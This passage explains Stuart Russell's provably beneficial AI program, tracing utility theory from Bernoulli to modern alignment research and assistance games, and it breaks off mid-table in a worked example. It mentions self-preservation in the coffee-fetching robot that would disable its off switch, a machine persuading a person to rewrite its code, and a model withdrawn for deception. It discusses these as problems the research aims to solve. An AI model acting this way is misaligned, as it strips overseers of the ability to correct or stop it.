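# Preference utilitarianism and the provably beneficial AI program: foundations, objections and replies

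## What does the provably beneficial AI program propose?

Provably beneficial AI is a research program that aims to build machines that serve people's preferences while remaining uncertain what those preferences are. Its chief author is Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, who co-founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI there. He also wrote the widely used textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* with Peter Norvig, and explained the program to general readers in *Human Compatible* (2019). The proposal is about engineering, but it takes its central concept, preference, from economics and philosophy, where people have long argued about it.

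Russell criticizes what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people supply a fixed objective and the machine finds the actions that best achieve it. This works well for chess programs and route finders, but it causes trouble when the objective leaves something out and the machine is capable enough to achieve that objective anyway. King Midas, for example, asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and his food and family turned to gold too. Russell also describes a household robot with hungry children to feed and an empty refrigerator. The robot has information about the nutritional value of the family cat but none about its sentimental value, so it cooks the cat. Nobody had thought to rule that out, and Russell thinks there is very little chance of anyone listing everything of that kind in advance.

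Russell therefore changes the definition of success. On the usual definition, a machine is intelligent insofar as we can expect its actions to achieve its objectives. Russell wants machines that are *beneficial*, meaning that we can expect their actions to achieve people's objectives. His reason, given in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, is that human beings are entitled to pursue their own objectives and machines are not.

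### The three principles

Russell sums up the approach in three principles, which he intends as a guide for researchers and developers, not as laws for machines to follow. A designer working from these principles has to give the machine an objective, a state of uncertainty and a way of learning, and hopes that good conduct will follow. The robots in Isaac Asimov's fiction, by contrast, obey rules of conduct called the Three Laws of Robotics.

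1. "The machine's only objective is to maximize the realization of human preferences." Such a machine puts no value on its own survival. It might still protect itself, for instance because its owner would be unhappy about a repair bill.

2. "The machine is initially uncertain about what those preferences are." A machine that is certain of its objective has no use for people shouting at it to stop, since on its information the plan is already the best one. An uncertain machine can treat the shouting as evidence of a mistake.

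3. "The ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behavior." Behavior here is a broad category. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, counts requests, commands and inaction as well as choices, along with the artifacts and social structures that people have built.

The third principle raises the worry that a machine learning from people will pick up their vices. Russell answers with the case of an official who takes bribes because his salary will not pay for his children's education. He argues that a machine watching the official should learn that he badly wants his children to do well, and should look for ways to help that harm nobody else. It has no more reason to start taking bribes than a criminologist has to start stealing. The answer is fair, but it assumes that the machine can distinguish the motive from the act and that the motive is decent. Russell concedes that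 people who actively want others to suffer may need different treatment.

### Preference, utility and prior

By a preference, Russell means a ranking of whole future lives, which is much broader than the everyday sense of wanting coffee now or picking the aisle seat. He illustrates this with two imaginary films, each showing a future life you might lead, in so much detail that watching it amounts to living it. After watching both, you could say which life you prefer, or that you do not mind either way. Such a preference covers everything the person cares about, however far in the future, and that may include the fate of grandchildren or strangers. In the more technical wording of Russell's 2022 essay, people have "preferences among lotteries over complete futures", where a lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability attached to each.

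Single choices and passing wants are at best clues to preferences of this kind. Someone who skips the gym tonight does what she feels like doing, but we can't infer from that which of two lives she would pick after seeing both through to the end. In Russell's chess example, a player makes a move that leads to defeat, and a machine that assumed perfect rationality would have to conclude that the player preferred to lose. To avoid such conclusions, the machine needs some account of how human thinking falls short, so that it can infer the preference behind flawed behavior.

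Russell still ties preferences to choice, though. He thinks it is probably meaningless to say that a person has a preference that would make no difference to any choice they make or might make. The two films fit this view because they set up a hypothetical choice, but nobody will ever face that choice, which may limit how much the test establishes. Russell claims that an adult has roughly consistent preferences over future lives, not that people are rational, and he admits that even this consistency is an idealization, if only because nobody is born with the preferences they hold as an adult.

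Russell also allows for some inconsistency in human preferences. Suppose a man prefers pineapple pizza to sausage, sausage to plain, and plain to pineapple. Whichever pizza he gets, he would rather have one of the others. A helpful robot can satisfy only the consistent part of his preferences, which might be that he prefers any pizza to none.

Russell can also rely on a weaker claim, that adults can recognize a catastrophic future when someone describes it clearly to them. This is enough if the aim is only to avoid catastrophe, and it is much easier to accept. But a machine that could only tell catastrophes from other futures would have little basis for choosing between two tolerable futures, or between helping one person and helping another. Most of the philosophical objections to the program apply to the stronger claim.

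A designer can compute with these ideas by using three concepts from decision theory. A *utility function* assigns higher numbers to preferred outcomes. The *expected utility* of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A *prior* is the set of probabilities an agent assigns before it sees new evidence.

Suppose a household robot has to order a pizza for a guest and has no information on whether she eats meat. Say a sausage pizza has a utility of 10 for her if she eats meat and 0 if she doesn't, while a plain pizza has a utility of 6 either way. The robot's prior is fifty-fifty, so sausage has an expected utility of 5 and plain has 6, and the robot orders plain. If it had first seen her reach for a ham sandwich and raised the probability that she eats meat to 90 percent, sausage would have had an expected utility of 9, and the robot would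 have ordered that instead. Without that evidence, its best option would have been to ask her, because half the time her answer would lead to a pizza worth 10 and half the time to one worth 6, for an average of 8. The robot is uncertain about the guest's own utility function, and the program's formal models, called assistance games, are built on the same kind of uncertainty. In these games, a human and a machine share the human's payoff, but only the human knows what it is.

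### Whose values?

*Provably Beneficial AI*, a set of slides from 2017, gives an earlier version of Russell's three principles, in which the machine maximizes the realization of human *values*. By 2019 he had changed the word to "preferences" because readers kept misunderstanding "values". In economics and AI, "value" is roughly a synonym for utility and measures how desirable anything is, "from pizza to paradise", but in ordinary usage, values are what people consult when they face a moral dilemma. Readers who took the word in its ordinary sense thought Russell was proposing that engineers install a moral code, and asked him whose code it would be.

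In *Human Compatible*, Russell proposes that the machine learn to predict, for each person separately, which life that person would prefer, and treat its predictions as uncertain and incomplete. He opposes building in anyone's values, because getting them exactly right is so hard and getting them wrong could be disastrous. In principle, the machine would keep billions of models, one per person, without adopting anyone's preferences as its own. Russell did not think this number excessive, since Facebook already kept more than two billion individual profiles.

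The question came up again in Russell's exchange with Nathan Gardels, the editor-in-chief of the magazine *Noema*. Gardels had written an essay arguing that talk of aligning AI with human values fails because humanity has never agreed on one conception of the good life. He printed Russell's reply in *Human-Compatible AI*. Russell wrote that he knew of nobody in the field who believed in a single universal set of values to put into the machine. He also did not find plurality hard to handle. If a simple utilitarian AI maximizes the sum of everybody's utilities, its choice will reflect Chinese people's supposed communitarianism when its action affects only them, and Americans' supposed individualism when it affects only them. When an action affects both groups and their preferences conflict, somebody has to make trade-offs, whether the choice falls to an AI system, the United Nations, Microsoft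 or God.

This seems a good reply to the charge that engineers would be imposing their own picture of the good life. It is a weaker reply to Gardels's deeper worry, because a rule for trading one person's preferences against another's is itself a moral commitment, and people disagree about such rules much as they disagree about the good life. Adding up utilities is one rule among several. Russell next wrote to Gardels that if a person's deeply held religious belief requires killing you, we would say that your right to life wins "every time", and that this puts an upper bound on the weight such beliefs can have. But adding up utilities can't guarantee that result, because with enough believers, or strong enough feelings, the total could favor killing you. A guarantee would need a limit from outside the sum, such as a right. Russell's remark was informal and should not be read too strictly,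 and in the book he treats equal weight for everyone as a simple starting point that needs many caveats. Still, working out what each person prefers may be easier than deciding how to weigh one person's preferences against another's.

Russell also responds to objections by saying that he is not trying to equip machines to resolve moral dilemmas. Dilemmas have good arguments on both sides, whereas the survival of the human race is not a dilemma, and Russell thinks machines could get most dilemmas wrong without catastrophic results. That may well be true, and it is sensible for someone worried about extinction to put survival first. But this leaves open what a machine that is safe in this sense should do on an ordinary day, when its actions help some people and harm others.

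### What "provably" promises

Russell calls "provably" "an aspiration rather than a promise". In the 2017 slides, he hoped for a theorem that the human is provably better off with the robot than without it. *Human Compatible* gives a more careful version. If a machine has specified components and learns in specified ways, then with very high probability its behavior will be very close in value, for humans, to the best that any machine with the same computing power and physical abilities could achieve. This should remain true however capable the components become.

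The guarantee is relative to the best achievable behavior because perfect behavior is out of reach. Russell doubts that any physical machine could play even Go perfectly. The guarantee holds only with high probability because a machine that learns from evidence can always be misled by an unlikely run of it. If a roulette ball lands on zero forty times in a row, for example, it is sensible to conclude that someone has rigged the table, but in rare cases that conclusion will be false.

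The larger limitation is the assumptions behind the proofs. Engineers prove results about perfectly rigid beams, which do not exist, and the results apply to steel only when the forces are small enough. Security researchers prove that a system protects a password, and then an attacker recovers it from the sound of the keyboard. Similarly, a designer might prove that a machine cannot rewrite its own code, but the machine might still learn to persuade a person to rewrite it. Russell's early theorems also assume a rational human, which he thinks is probably a much worse assumption than a rigid beam.

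Russell assumes that people care about what happens, in the sense of having fairly coherent and fairly stable preferences about the future. He cannot relax this assumption in the usual way, because without it, he writes, "beneficial" has no meaning and the enterprise has no purpose. So a proof of the kind he wants could show that a machine serves human preferences, but not that preferences are the right thing to serve, because that is one of its premises.

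### Russell's position in 2025 and 2026

On 27 February 2025 Russell presented the program at a colloquium of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. Cheng reports in *Write-up of the Ethics in AI Colloquium* that Russell rejected the forecast that artificial general intelligence, which he defined as AI that can quickly learn to match or exceed a human at any task, would arrive within a decade. He argued partly that transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, cannot stop and think about a hard question, but models that reason at length before answering have made this point outdated. His main argument, which does not depend on the timetable, was that the field should move away from giant black boxes and towards systems with some kind of mathematical safety guarantee.

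Russell also said in his 2025 talk that many AI researchers build utilitarian assumptions into their algorithms without noticing, although the right way to interpret behavior often depends on the circumstances that produced it. According to Cheng, he then asked the audience whose preferences a machine should attend to (its designer's, its user's, everybody's, or some weighted mixture); how much the preferences of future generations should count; and whether a machine should respect preferences that result from people manipulating one another for their own benefit. Russell had raised versions of all three questions in print years earlier, and the fact that he raised them again suggests that he did not consider them solved.

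In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed it to be deceptive and otherwise misaligned. "I think it's about time," Russell said in the interview for The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. A Ukrainian account of the interview, InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), suggests that he was restating his position, although the headline sounds like a retreat. Russell said that he had first used the language of alignment in 2014 and now regrets it, because it leads people to think that the only solution is a machine that knows exactly what they want, which he considers unattainable. His second principle does not require such a machine. A machine built on that principle starts out uncertain about human preferences, and its safety is supposed to come from that uncertainty.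 In the same interview he criticized a proposal from Anthropic's leadership to slow the pace of AI development and called instead for mandatory state certification before release, as with passenger aircraft.

The program thus rests on the claims that machines should serve human preferences and that they should be uncertain what those preferences are. Someone could hold one without the other. For example, a critic might agree that a powerful machine should be uncertain about its objective, but think it should be uncertain about people's welfare, or about what morality requires, rather than about what people prefer.

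## How did AI come to define intelligence as maximizing utility?

Russell's program relies on the idea, much older than computers, that acting intelligently means choosing the action that best serves one's objectives, given the evidence. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* he traces this idea from Aristotle through the mathematicians of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries to the economic theory of the 1940s, and from there into AI. He wants to discard the machine with a fixed objective, which AI developed from this tradition, but he keeps most of the rest, including the utility function.

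### Means, ends and probabilities

Aristotle wrote in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that "we deliberate not about ends, but about means." In his example, a doctor takes healing for granted as the end and deliberates only about how to achieve it. Russell draws from this the view that a rational action is one we can expect to achieve the agent's objectives. But later in the same work, Aristotle describes cleverness, the ability to hit whatever target one has set, and counts it as practical wisdom only if the target is good. AI researchers eventually adopted a definition of intelligence closer to cleverness than to practical wisdom.

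Choosing means is harder when an action's outcome is uncertain. In 1662 the French theologian Antoine Arnauld, writing with Pierre Nicole, argued that people should weigh a good or an evil by its probability as well as its size. They described a game in which ten players each put in a coin and one of them takes the lot. Each player could win nine coins or lose one, but is nine times as likely to lose as to win. The expected gain (a tenth of nine coins) therefore equals the expected loss (nine tenths of one coin), and the game is fair. The general rule is to choose whatever has the highest expected value, which is the same kind of weighted average as expected utility.

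### What Bernoulli's logarithm changed

For some gambles this rule gives absurd advice. The most famous is the St Petersburg gamble, which Nicolas Bernoulli devised in 1713 and his cousin Daniel analyzed in 1738. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The player gets 1 ducat if this happens on the first toss, and the prize doubles with each additional toss.

| First heads on toss | Probability | Prize (ducats) | Probability × prize | Utility of prize | Probability × utility |
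|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 4 | 1/2 | 2 | 1/4 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 8 | 1/2 | 3 | 3/16 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 16 | 1/2 | 4 | 1/8 |
| Sum over all tosses | 1 | | infinite | | 1 |

Each row adds half a ducat to the expected value, and there are infinitely many rows, so the expected value is infinite. Arnauld's rule implies that a person should give everything they own to play. Yet half of all games pay one ducat, and fifteen in sixteen pay 8 ducats or less.

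Daniel Bernoulli answered that the worth of a gain depends on what the person already has, so an extra ducat matters more to a pauper than to a rich man. He proposed that utility grows with the logarithm of wealth, so every doubling of wealth adds the same utility. The last two columns of the table apply this to a player who owns nothing else, counting one unit of utility per doubling. The contributions now shrink quickly and add up to 1, which is the utility of 2 ducats, so the gamble is worth 2 ducats to this player. By the same formula, it is worth about 4 ducats to someone who already owns 100 and about 6 to someone who owns 1,000.

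Bernoulli could also explain why two sensible people might disagree about a gamble. In his example, a very poor man finds a lottery ticket with an even chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing. Its expected value is 10,000 ducats, but Bernoulli thought the poor man would be wise to sell it for 9,000 and a rich man would be wise to buy it, because the utility of a ducat depends on who holds it. Russell singles out this change from an external quantity, money, to an internal one, utility. The logarithm itself was only a plausible guess, and the mathematician Karl Menger pointed out in 1934 that if a gamble's prizes grow fast enough, the expected logarithm becomes infinite too.

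### Getting utilities from choices

Bernoulli began with an assumption about how much good money does people and worked out what they should choose. In the twentieth century, several theorists instead worked out utilities from choices. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey did this first, in *Truth and Probability*, written in 1926. He imagined a traveler at a crossroads who thinks he knows the right road and sees someone across the fields he could ask. How far the traveler would go out of his way to ask depends on how bad it would be to take the wrong road and on how confident he is. His choice therefore reflects both a utility and a degree of belief, and Ramsey needed a way to separate them.

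Ramsey started with an event the person does not care about in itself, such as the fall of a coin, and two prizes of which she prefers one. If she does not mind which prize goes with heads, she must think heads and tails equally likely. An even chance can then be used to measure utility. If she is indifferent between a trip to Rome for sure and an even chance of Paris or Oslo, then Rome lies halfway between Paris and Oslo in utility. Once enough utilities are known, her bets on other events show how likely she thinks those events are.

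The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the best-known version in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). They took the probabilities as given and asked what must be true of a person's preferences among lotteries for a utility function to describe them. In the form most textbooks now use, there are four conditions, or axioms:

- *Completeness* means that, given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
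- *Transitivity* means that an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- *Continuity* means that if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then some lottery between A and C is exactly as good to the agent as B for sure. Someone who would not accept even the tiniest chance of death for an ordinary gain violates this axiom.
- *Independence* means that an agent who prefers A to B still prefers A when each comes as part of a larger lottery that is otherwise the same. If you prefer tea to coffee, you should prefer a coin toss between tea and water to a coin toss between coffee and water.

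Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms, we can assign every outcome a number, called its utility, so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

Suppose Maya ranks four ways to spend an evening, with a concert first, then a film, then dinner with friends, then a night at home. The concert is assigned a utility of 1 and the night at home 0. She then chooses between the film for certain and a lottery that gives her the concert with some probability and otherwise a night at home. She takes the lottery if the chance of the concert is 90 percent, takes the film if it is 50 percent, and has no preference if it is 70 percent. The film's utility is therefore 0.7. The same procedure might give dinner a utility of 0.4. These numbers imply how she should choose between options she hasn't yet been offered. For example, she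 should choose dinner for certain over a coin toss between the film and a night at home, because the coin toss has an expected utility of only 0.35.

The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If we multiply every number by 100 and add 20, home becomes 20, dinner 60, the film 90 and the concert 120. The coin toss now has an expected utility of 55, which is still less than dinner's 60, and Maya's other choices don't change either. Utility in this sense has no fixed zero or unit, much like temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit. We can compare gaps (the film is further above home than it is below the concert), but we can't say that the film is seven tenths as good as the concert. We also can't conclude that Maya and another person care equally about something because both give it a utility of 0.7. This became a problem when the economist John Harsanyi applied the same axioms to choices that affect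 whole groups.

The numbers also don't explain Maya's preferences. The film has a higher utility than dinner because she prefers it, not the other way around. Her 0.7 might mean that she loves films or that she hates to risk a dull night at home, and her choices among these lotteries cannot show which. Bernoulli meant utility to be a benefit that gives people a reason to choose as they do, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility is a compact description of those choices. People who use the same word for both can easily confuse them.

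In most real decisions, unlike in a casino, nobody supplies the probabilities. The statistician Leonard Savage dealt with this in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) by considering preferences among acts whose results depend on facts the agent does not know. A businessman who would buy a property if he knew the Democrats would win the next election, and also if he knew the Republicans would win, should buy it without waiting for the result. Savage proved that an agent who follows this principle and several others chooses as if he had both a utility function and his own probabilities. Those probabilities serve as a prior, so Savage's version suits a robot in a kitchen better than one that assumes the odds are given.

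### How the idea entered AI

When AI began in the 1940s and 1950s, its founders needed a notion of intelligence to aim for. Some tried to imitate human thinking, but Russell recounts that the field adopted rationality as its goal instead. The result was the standard model, which takes several forms.

In planning, the designer supplies a goal and a number for each action, and the program searches for the sequence of actions that reaches the goal with the lowest total. For a route finder, the goal might be to arrive at the airport, and the numbers might be minutes of travel. If every action has a known effect, the program does not need probabilities.

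In reinforcement learning, a program receives numerical rewards as it acts, and chance partly determines what happens. The designer sets a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. With a factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts as 8.1. The program learns a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation, that earns the highest expected total of discounted rewards. This is again maximizing expected utility, with the discounted total as the utility.

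Neighboring fields had adopted the same pattern. Control theorists, who design systems such as autopilots, minimize a cost function. Operations researchers maximize rewards, statisticians minimize expected loss, and economists maximize the utility of individuals, the welfare of groups or the profit of corporations. Russell calls the standard model "a pillar of twentieth-century technology", and its use across so many fields may explain why few people in any one of them thought to question it.

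Russell and Norvig's textbook, first published in 1995, taught AI as the design of rational agents. An agent here is anything that perceives and acts, from a thermostat to a nation. In *Human Compatible*, Russell applies the idea to the bacterium *E. coli*, which swims for longer when it senses that glucose is increasing and tumbles more when it senses a decrease. This behavior is likely to get it more glucose, given what it has perceived, so it has some intelligence, but only a little because it never learns. If every trail of glucose led to a spot of poison, it would keep following them.

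In the 1980s AI researchers stopped assuming that a machine has complete information about the state of the world and the effects of its actions, and adopted probability theory to handle the uncertainty. They still assumed that it has complete information about its objective. Russell finds it unclear why they did not see that the objective can be uncertain too, since a program that recommends medical treatment, for instance, starts without information about what the patient, the relatives and the insurer each want.

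Part of the explanation may be mathematical. A machine that will never learn more about the objective can replace the possible utility functions with their average without doing any worse. The pizza-ordering robot described earlier could do this by valuing sausage at 5 and plain at 6. The shortcut fails if the guest can answer a question, because asking her is worth 8 on average and the averages don't include that option.

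### What the fourth edition changed

The textbook has since changed its definition. The fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence* (Russell and Norvig, 2020) no longer assumes that an agent has a fixed and known objective. The agent may instead be uncertain about the true objectives of the people it acts for. The book's example is a self-driving car. Reaching the destination safely is an incomplete objective, because every road carries some risk and a car designed only for safety would stay in the garage. Somebody has to decide how much risk a quicker trip is worth, how far the car may annoy other drivers and how gently it should brake, and it is hard to settle all of this in advance.

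The change was smaller than the new definition suggests. *Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that almost all of its technical material still reflects the standard model, because almost all AI research had taken place within it. A student who read the whole book would therefore still mostly learn how to optimize a given objective. Parts of a few chapters present the newer framework, covering machines that let people switch them off, assistance games and learning preferences from observed choices. A later chapter raises the possibility that people do not have consistent preferences, individually or as a group.

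### Where Russell thinks the mistake lies

Russell writes in *Human Compatible* that "the very definition of success in AI is wrong." He thinks it was a mistake to apply to machines a definition that suits people, because only people are entitled to pursue their own ends. He asks whose objectives people would pursue, if not their own.

Utility numbers describe preferences Maya already had, whereas a machine's designer writes the numbers first and the machine's behavior follows from them. If the numbers describe Maya badly, she carries on as before and somebody corrects the numbers. But a machine acts on its designer's numbers even when they are bad, and a capable machine may do serious damage as a result.

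This suggests that Russell's point about entitlement is not quite central to the problem. He accepts that the standard model would be fine, as a special case of his own, if people could write down their objectives completely and correctly. The problem arises because designers know things about their objectives that they cannot state, and it would arise whether or not machines had a right to their own goals. Entitlement matters more for deciding what to build instead. Economists have long studied how an employer can get an employee with different interests to do good work. Russell's robot is meant to have no interests of its own, so its designer should not need to give it incentives to be loyal, but must give it a way to learn what people want.

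In his alternative, the machine still maximizes expected utility, and the human it serves still has a utility function for the machine to learn about. If rational agents need not maximize expected utility, the consequences differ for these two assumptions.

### Does rationality require expected utility?

The usual argument for the axioms is that people who violate them can lose money for nothing. If Russell's man with the circular taste in pizza will pay a cent to swap any pizza for one he prefers, a trader can move him from plain to sausage, from sausage to pineapple, and from pineapple back to plain, leaving him three cents poorer with the pizza he started with. Philosophers call this a money pump. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an online introduction to why anyone should expect an advanced AI to reason with probabilities and utilities, relies on such arguments.

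The man might foresee the whole sequence and refuse the first swap. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson answers this objection in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) with more elaborate pumps that work on agents who look ahead. He thinks such pumps support the other axioms as well as transitivity.

The replies have been most effective on completeness. A woman might be unable to rank a career in law against a career in music. She is not indifferent between them, because adding a thousand dollars to the lawyer's salary would not make her prefer law. If she has the law job with the extra thousand, swaps it for the music job, and later swaps the music job for the law job without the extra thousand, she ends up with something worse than she started with, even though neither swap went against her preferences.

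Elliott Thornley, in *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023), points out that she can protect herself with a simple policy of never choosing an option worse than one she has already turned down. After giving up the better-paid law job, she will refuse the worse-paid one, so nobody can pump money out of her, even though she still doesn't rank law against music. Thornley also objects more broadly that people often cite theorems like von Neumann and Morgenstern's as proof that an agent must maximize expected utility or else choose strategies that leave it worse off than an available alternative. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies only to agents who satisfy its axioms, so it doesn't show that other agents will choose such strategies.

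Gustafsson could reply that Thornley's policy makes the woman's choice depend on an option that is already gone. He holds that a rational choice depends only on what still lies ahead. That principle has some appeal, but an argument that relies on it is no longer an argument from lost money, since the woman loses none if she follows Thornley's policy. John Wentworth and David Lorell give a different argument in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). They compare an agent with incomplete preferences to a committee whose members each have a veto. The members could often all expect to gain by trading away vetoes in advance, so a capable agent might tend to fill the gaps in its ranking over time. If this is right, it is a reason to expect complete preferences in some machines, but it does not show that a person with incomplete preferences is irrational.

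Critics have been attacking independence for longer. In the early 1950s the French economist Maurice Allais asked people to choose between a million for certain and a gamble with a 10 percent chance of five million, an 89 percent chance of one million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Many choose the certain million. He then offered an 11 percent chance of one million or a 10 percent chance of five million, with nothing otherwise, and many of the same people choose the chance of five million. No utility function fits both choices. The second pair of options is the first with an 89 percent chance of a million replaced by an 89 percent chance of nothing in both options, and independence implies that this change should not affect which option people prefer.

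Savage chose this way when Allais put the problem to him. On reflection he decided he had made a mistake and changed one of his answers. Others don't think choosing this way is a mistake. The philosopher Lara Buchak, for example, has defended a theory on which a rational person may care about both the weighted average of a gamble's outcomes and how they are spread, including how bad the worst one is.

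In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), Adam Bales examines the argument that advanced AI will act as if it maximizes expected utility, because it will avoid exploitation and only agents who act this way can do so. He concludes that the argument fails, but thinks that seeing how it fails helps in working out how to model such systems. Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, had raised a different problem in 2018. If outcomes can be entire histories of the world, any behavior fits some utility function. A man who keeps swapping one pizza for another, for example, might simply enjoy swapping. So we can't predict what a machine will do just from knowing that it maximizes some utility function, unless we also know something about what that function can contain.

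These results matter little for the machine in Russell's program, because a designer can try to build an expected-utility maximizer without proving that all rational agents are like that. They matter more for the human, because Russell's definition of a preference allows only for liking one life better or being indifferent between them. The woman with the two careers does neither, though a machine could still serve her, for example by leaving the choice to her. Philosophers who believe that some values are incommensurable think there are many such gaps in people's preferences. Where they are right, the utility function the machine is trying to learn does not exist.

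### Is intelligence more than reaching goals?

The ethicist David Leslie made a broader complaint in *Raging robots, hapless humans* (2019), his review of *Human Compatible* for *Nature*. He praised the book's attention to ethics and its discussion of how people misuse AI, but accused Russell of reducing intelligence to instrumental rationality, meaning skill at achieving given ends. Russell's cautionary tales include a robot that cooks the family cat and a system that gives everyone tumors to find a cure for cancer sooner, and Leslie found it hard to see any intelligence in them. He also thought that Russell comes close to admitting that instrumental skill is not the whole of intelligence, and so contradicts his own definition.

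This is partly a dispute about a word. Russell could call the quality "competence" and his warning would still hold, because a machine that is very good at finding means to a terrible end is dangerous. To refute the warning, Leslie would have to show that a machine could not become that good at finding means without also becoming wise about ends. Aristotle, at least, thought that people could be clever without being wise. Leslie also doubted that a "second intelligent species" would ever arrive, a view that was easier to defend in 2019 than it is now, but his objection to the definition does not depend on that forecast.

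The objection has more force when it concerns people. Leslie writes that intelligence is not an "engineering problem" but part of the human condition, and that it demands "continuous, critical self-reflection". People ask whether their goals are worth having, and sometimes give up a goal because they decide it isn't. A definition that takes objectives as given leaves this activity out. The omission matters less in a theory of how to get to the airport than in a machine that is supposed to learn what people want from their behavior, because some of that behavior is an attempt to find out what to want.

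### Economic ideas in current alignment research

Alignment research now goes well beyond Russell's program, and much of it deals with language models. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues read and annotated 94 papers for *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) to find out what researchers in this area take values to be. They started from four very widely cited papers, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, ranked these by citations, and kept the ones that treat value alignment as a central subject. Two team members annotated each paper using thirteen questions.

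They judged that 87 percent of the papers use utility maximization, openly or implicitly, and that 82 percent treat preferences as a stand-in for values. Only 9 percent base values on principles. Although 90 percent treat values as measurable, 79 percent neither define nor describe them, and 91 percent do not refer to any specific group whose values the system should follow.

The 87 percent figure describes one large branch of the field. All four starting papers concern training models on human feedback, directly or as a main theme, and a model trained that way usually maximizes a learned reward. Papers that cite them will mostly do the same, and Smart and colleagues themselves call the figure unsurprising for this reason. The annotators also disagreed more than the paper's summary suggests. The summary puts average agreement at around 85 percent, but the figures listed for fifteen questions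 average about 70. Annotators agreed 84 percent of the time on whether a paper uses utility maximization, so that result is fairly solid. They agreed only 51 percent of the time on whether a paper treats values as fixed or changing, which makes the reported 53 percent for "fixed" hard to rely on.

Smart and colleagues go further and argue that the economic framework commits researchers to seeing people as self-interested and as having a single underlying value. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not require this. Someone who gives most of her salary away can satisfy every axiom, and so can someone who cares about friendship, justice and good food. But the axioms do require the second person to be able to rank every combination of these against every other, and a critic who believes in many separate values could reasonably object.

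Many of these systems also learn from feedback in a way that resembles how Maya got her numbers. People compare pairs of responses, and a statistical model scores each response so that the gap between two scores determines how likely a person is to prefer one to the other. In the common Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 0 means an even chance, and a gap of 1 means about a 73 percent chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring response. As with utility, only the gaps matter and the zero is arbitrary. But the size of a gap here depends on how consistently people choose, whereas Maya's depended on the gambles she would accept. Ten thousand people who each slightly prefer one answer could therefore produce a larger gap than a population divided over something that matters enormously to everyone in it.

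Training then typically adjusts the language model to earn high scores while keeping the scoring model fixed as a single best guess. The resulting system has learned its objective from human behavior, as Russell's third principle requires, but pursues that objective as though there were no doubt about it.

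## How would a machine unsure of its objective behave, and what has been proved?

If a machine is certain of a badly chosen objective, the difficulty of stopping it may be a bigger problem than the harm it does. Suppose a robot's only objective is to fetch coffee. It places no value on its own survival, but as Russell puts it, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead," so the robot has a reason to disable its off switch. The same reasoning applies to almost any objective. A designer can't prevent this by leaving out a survival instinct, because the reason to stay switched on comes from the objective itself.

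Russell and his colleagues wanted to design a machine for which this reasoning fails. They have proved that it fails in some simple mathematical games, and much of the debate about the program is about how closely those games resemble real life.

### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the model that the research program now calls an assistance game. It builds on inverse reinforcement learning, an older technique in which a machine observes someone's behavior and infers what rewards would make that behavior sensible. The paper identifies two faults in using this technique to build a helper. First, a robot that watched someone make coffee and adopted the rewards it inferred would try to get coffee for itself. Second, the technique assumes that the person acts as an expert who is not being observed, but making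 coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach a robot to do it. A good teacher would explain the steps and show the robot where the spare beans are.

An assistance game has the following parts:

- a set of states of the world, S
- a set of actions for the human and another for the robot
- a rule that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions
- a set Θ of possible preferences, one of which, θ, is the human's
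- a reward function R, which gives the value of a state and a pair of actions to a human with preferences θ
- a prior over starting states and preferences, which both players have
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1

The game starts with a randomly drawn state and θ, and only the human sees θ. At each step both players see the state, act, and observe each other's action. Both receive the reward R, but the robot does not see its value. The solution is the pair of policies, one for each player, that maximizes the expected sum of discounted rewards.

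Because the human and the robot share one payoff, the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, even though neither teaching nor learning is written into their objectives. In line with Russell's first principle, the robot's only objective is to maximize the human's reward, so it never comes to seek coffee for itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that there is always an optimal pair of policies that depends only on the current state and the robot's current probabilities for θ, so the robot doesn't need to keep a record of most of what has happened.

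### Paperclips and staples

One of Russell's examples is small enough to solve by hand. Harriet values p paperclips and s staples at θp + (1 − θ)s dollars. Her θ is 0.49, so a paperclip is worth 49 cents to her and a staple 51 cents. The robot's prior is uniform, so it treats every value of θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Harriet moves first and can make two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each, and the game ends.

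Suppose first that the robot could not see what Harriet made. The expected value of its own output would be E[θ]p + (1 − E[θ])s, where E[θ] is the average of θ under its probabilities. That average is 0.5, so the robot would make 50 of each, as if it were certain that θ was 0.5. The pizza-ordering robot's uncertainty averaged out in the same way when it couldn't ask its guest a question. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that uncertainty about the objective always averages out like this once a robot has finished learning and acts alone.

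In the actual game, the robot does see what Harriet made. Her choices lead to these results:

| Harriet makes | Value to her | The robot then makes | Value to her | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | $1.02 | 90 staples | $45.90 | $46.92 |
| 1 of each | $1.00 | 50 of each | $50.00 | $51.00 |
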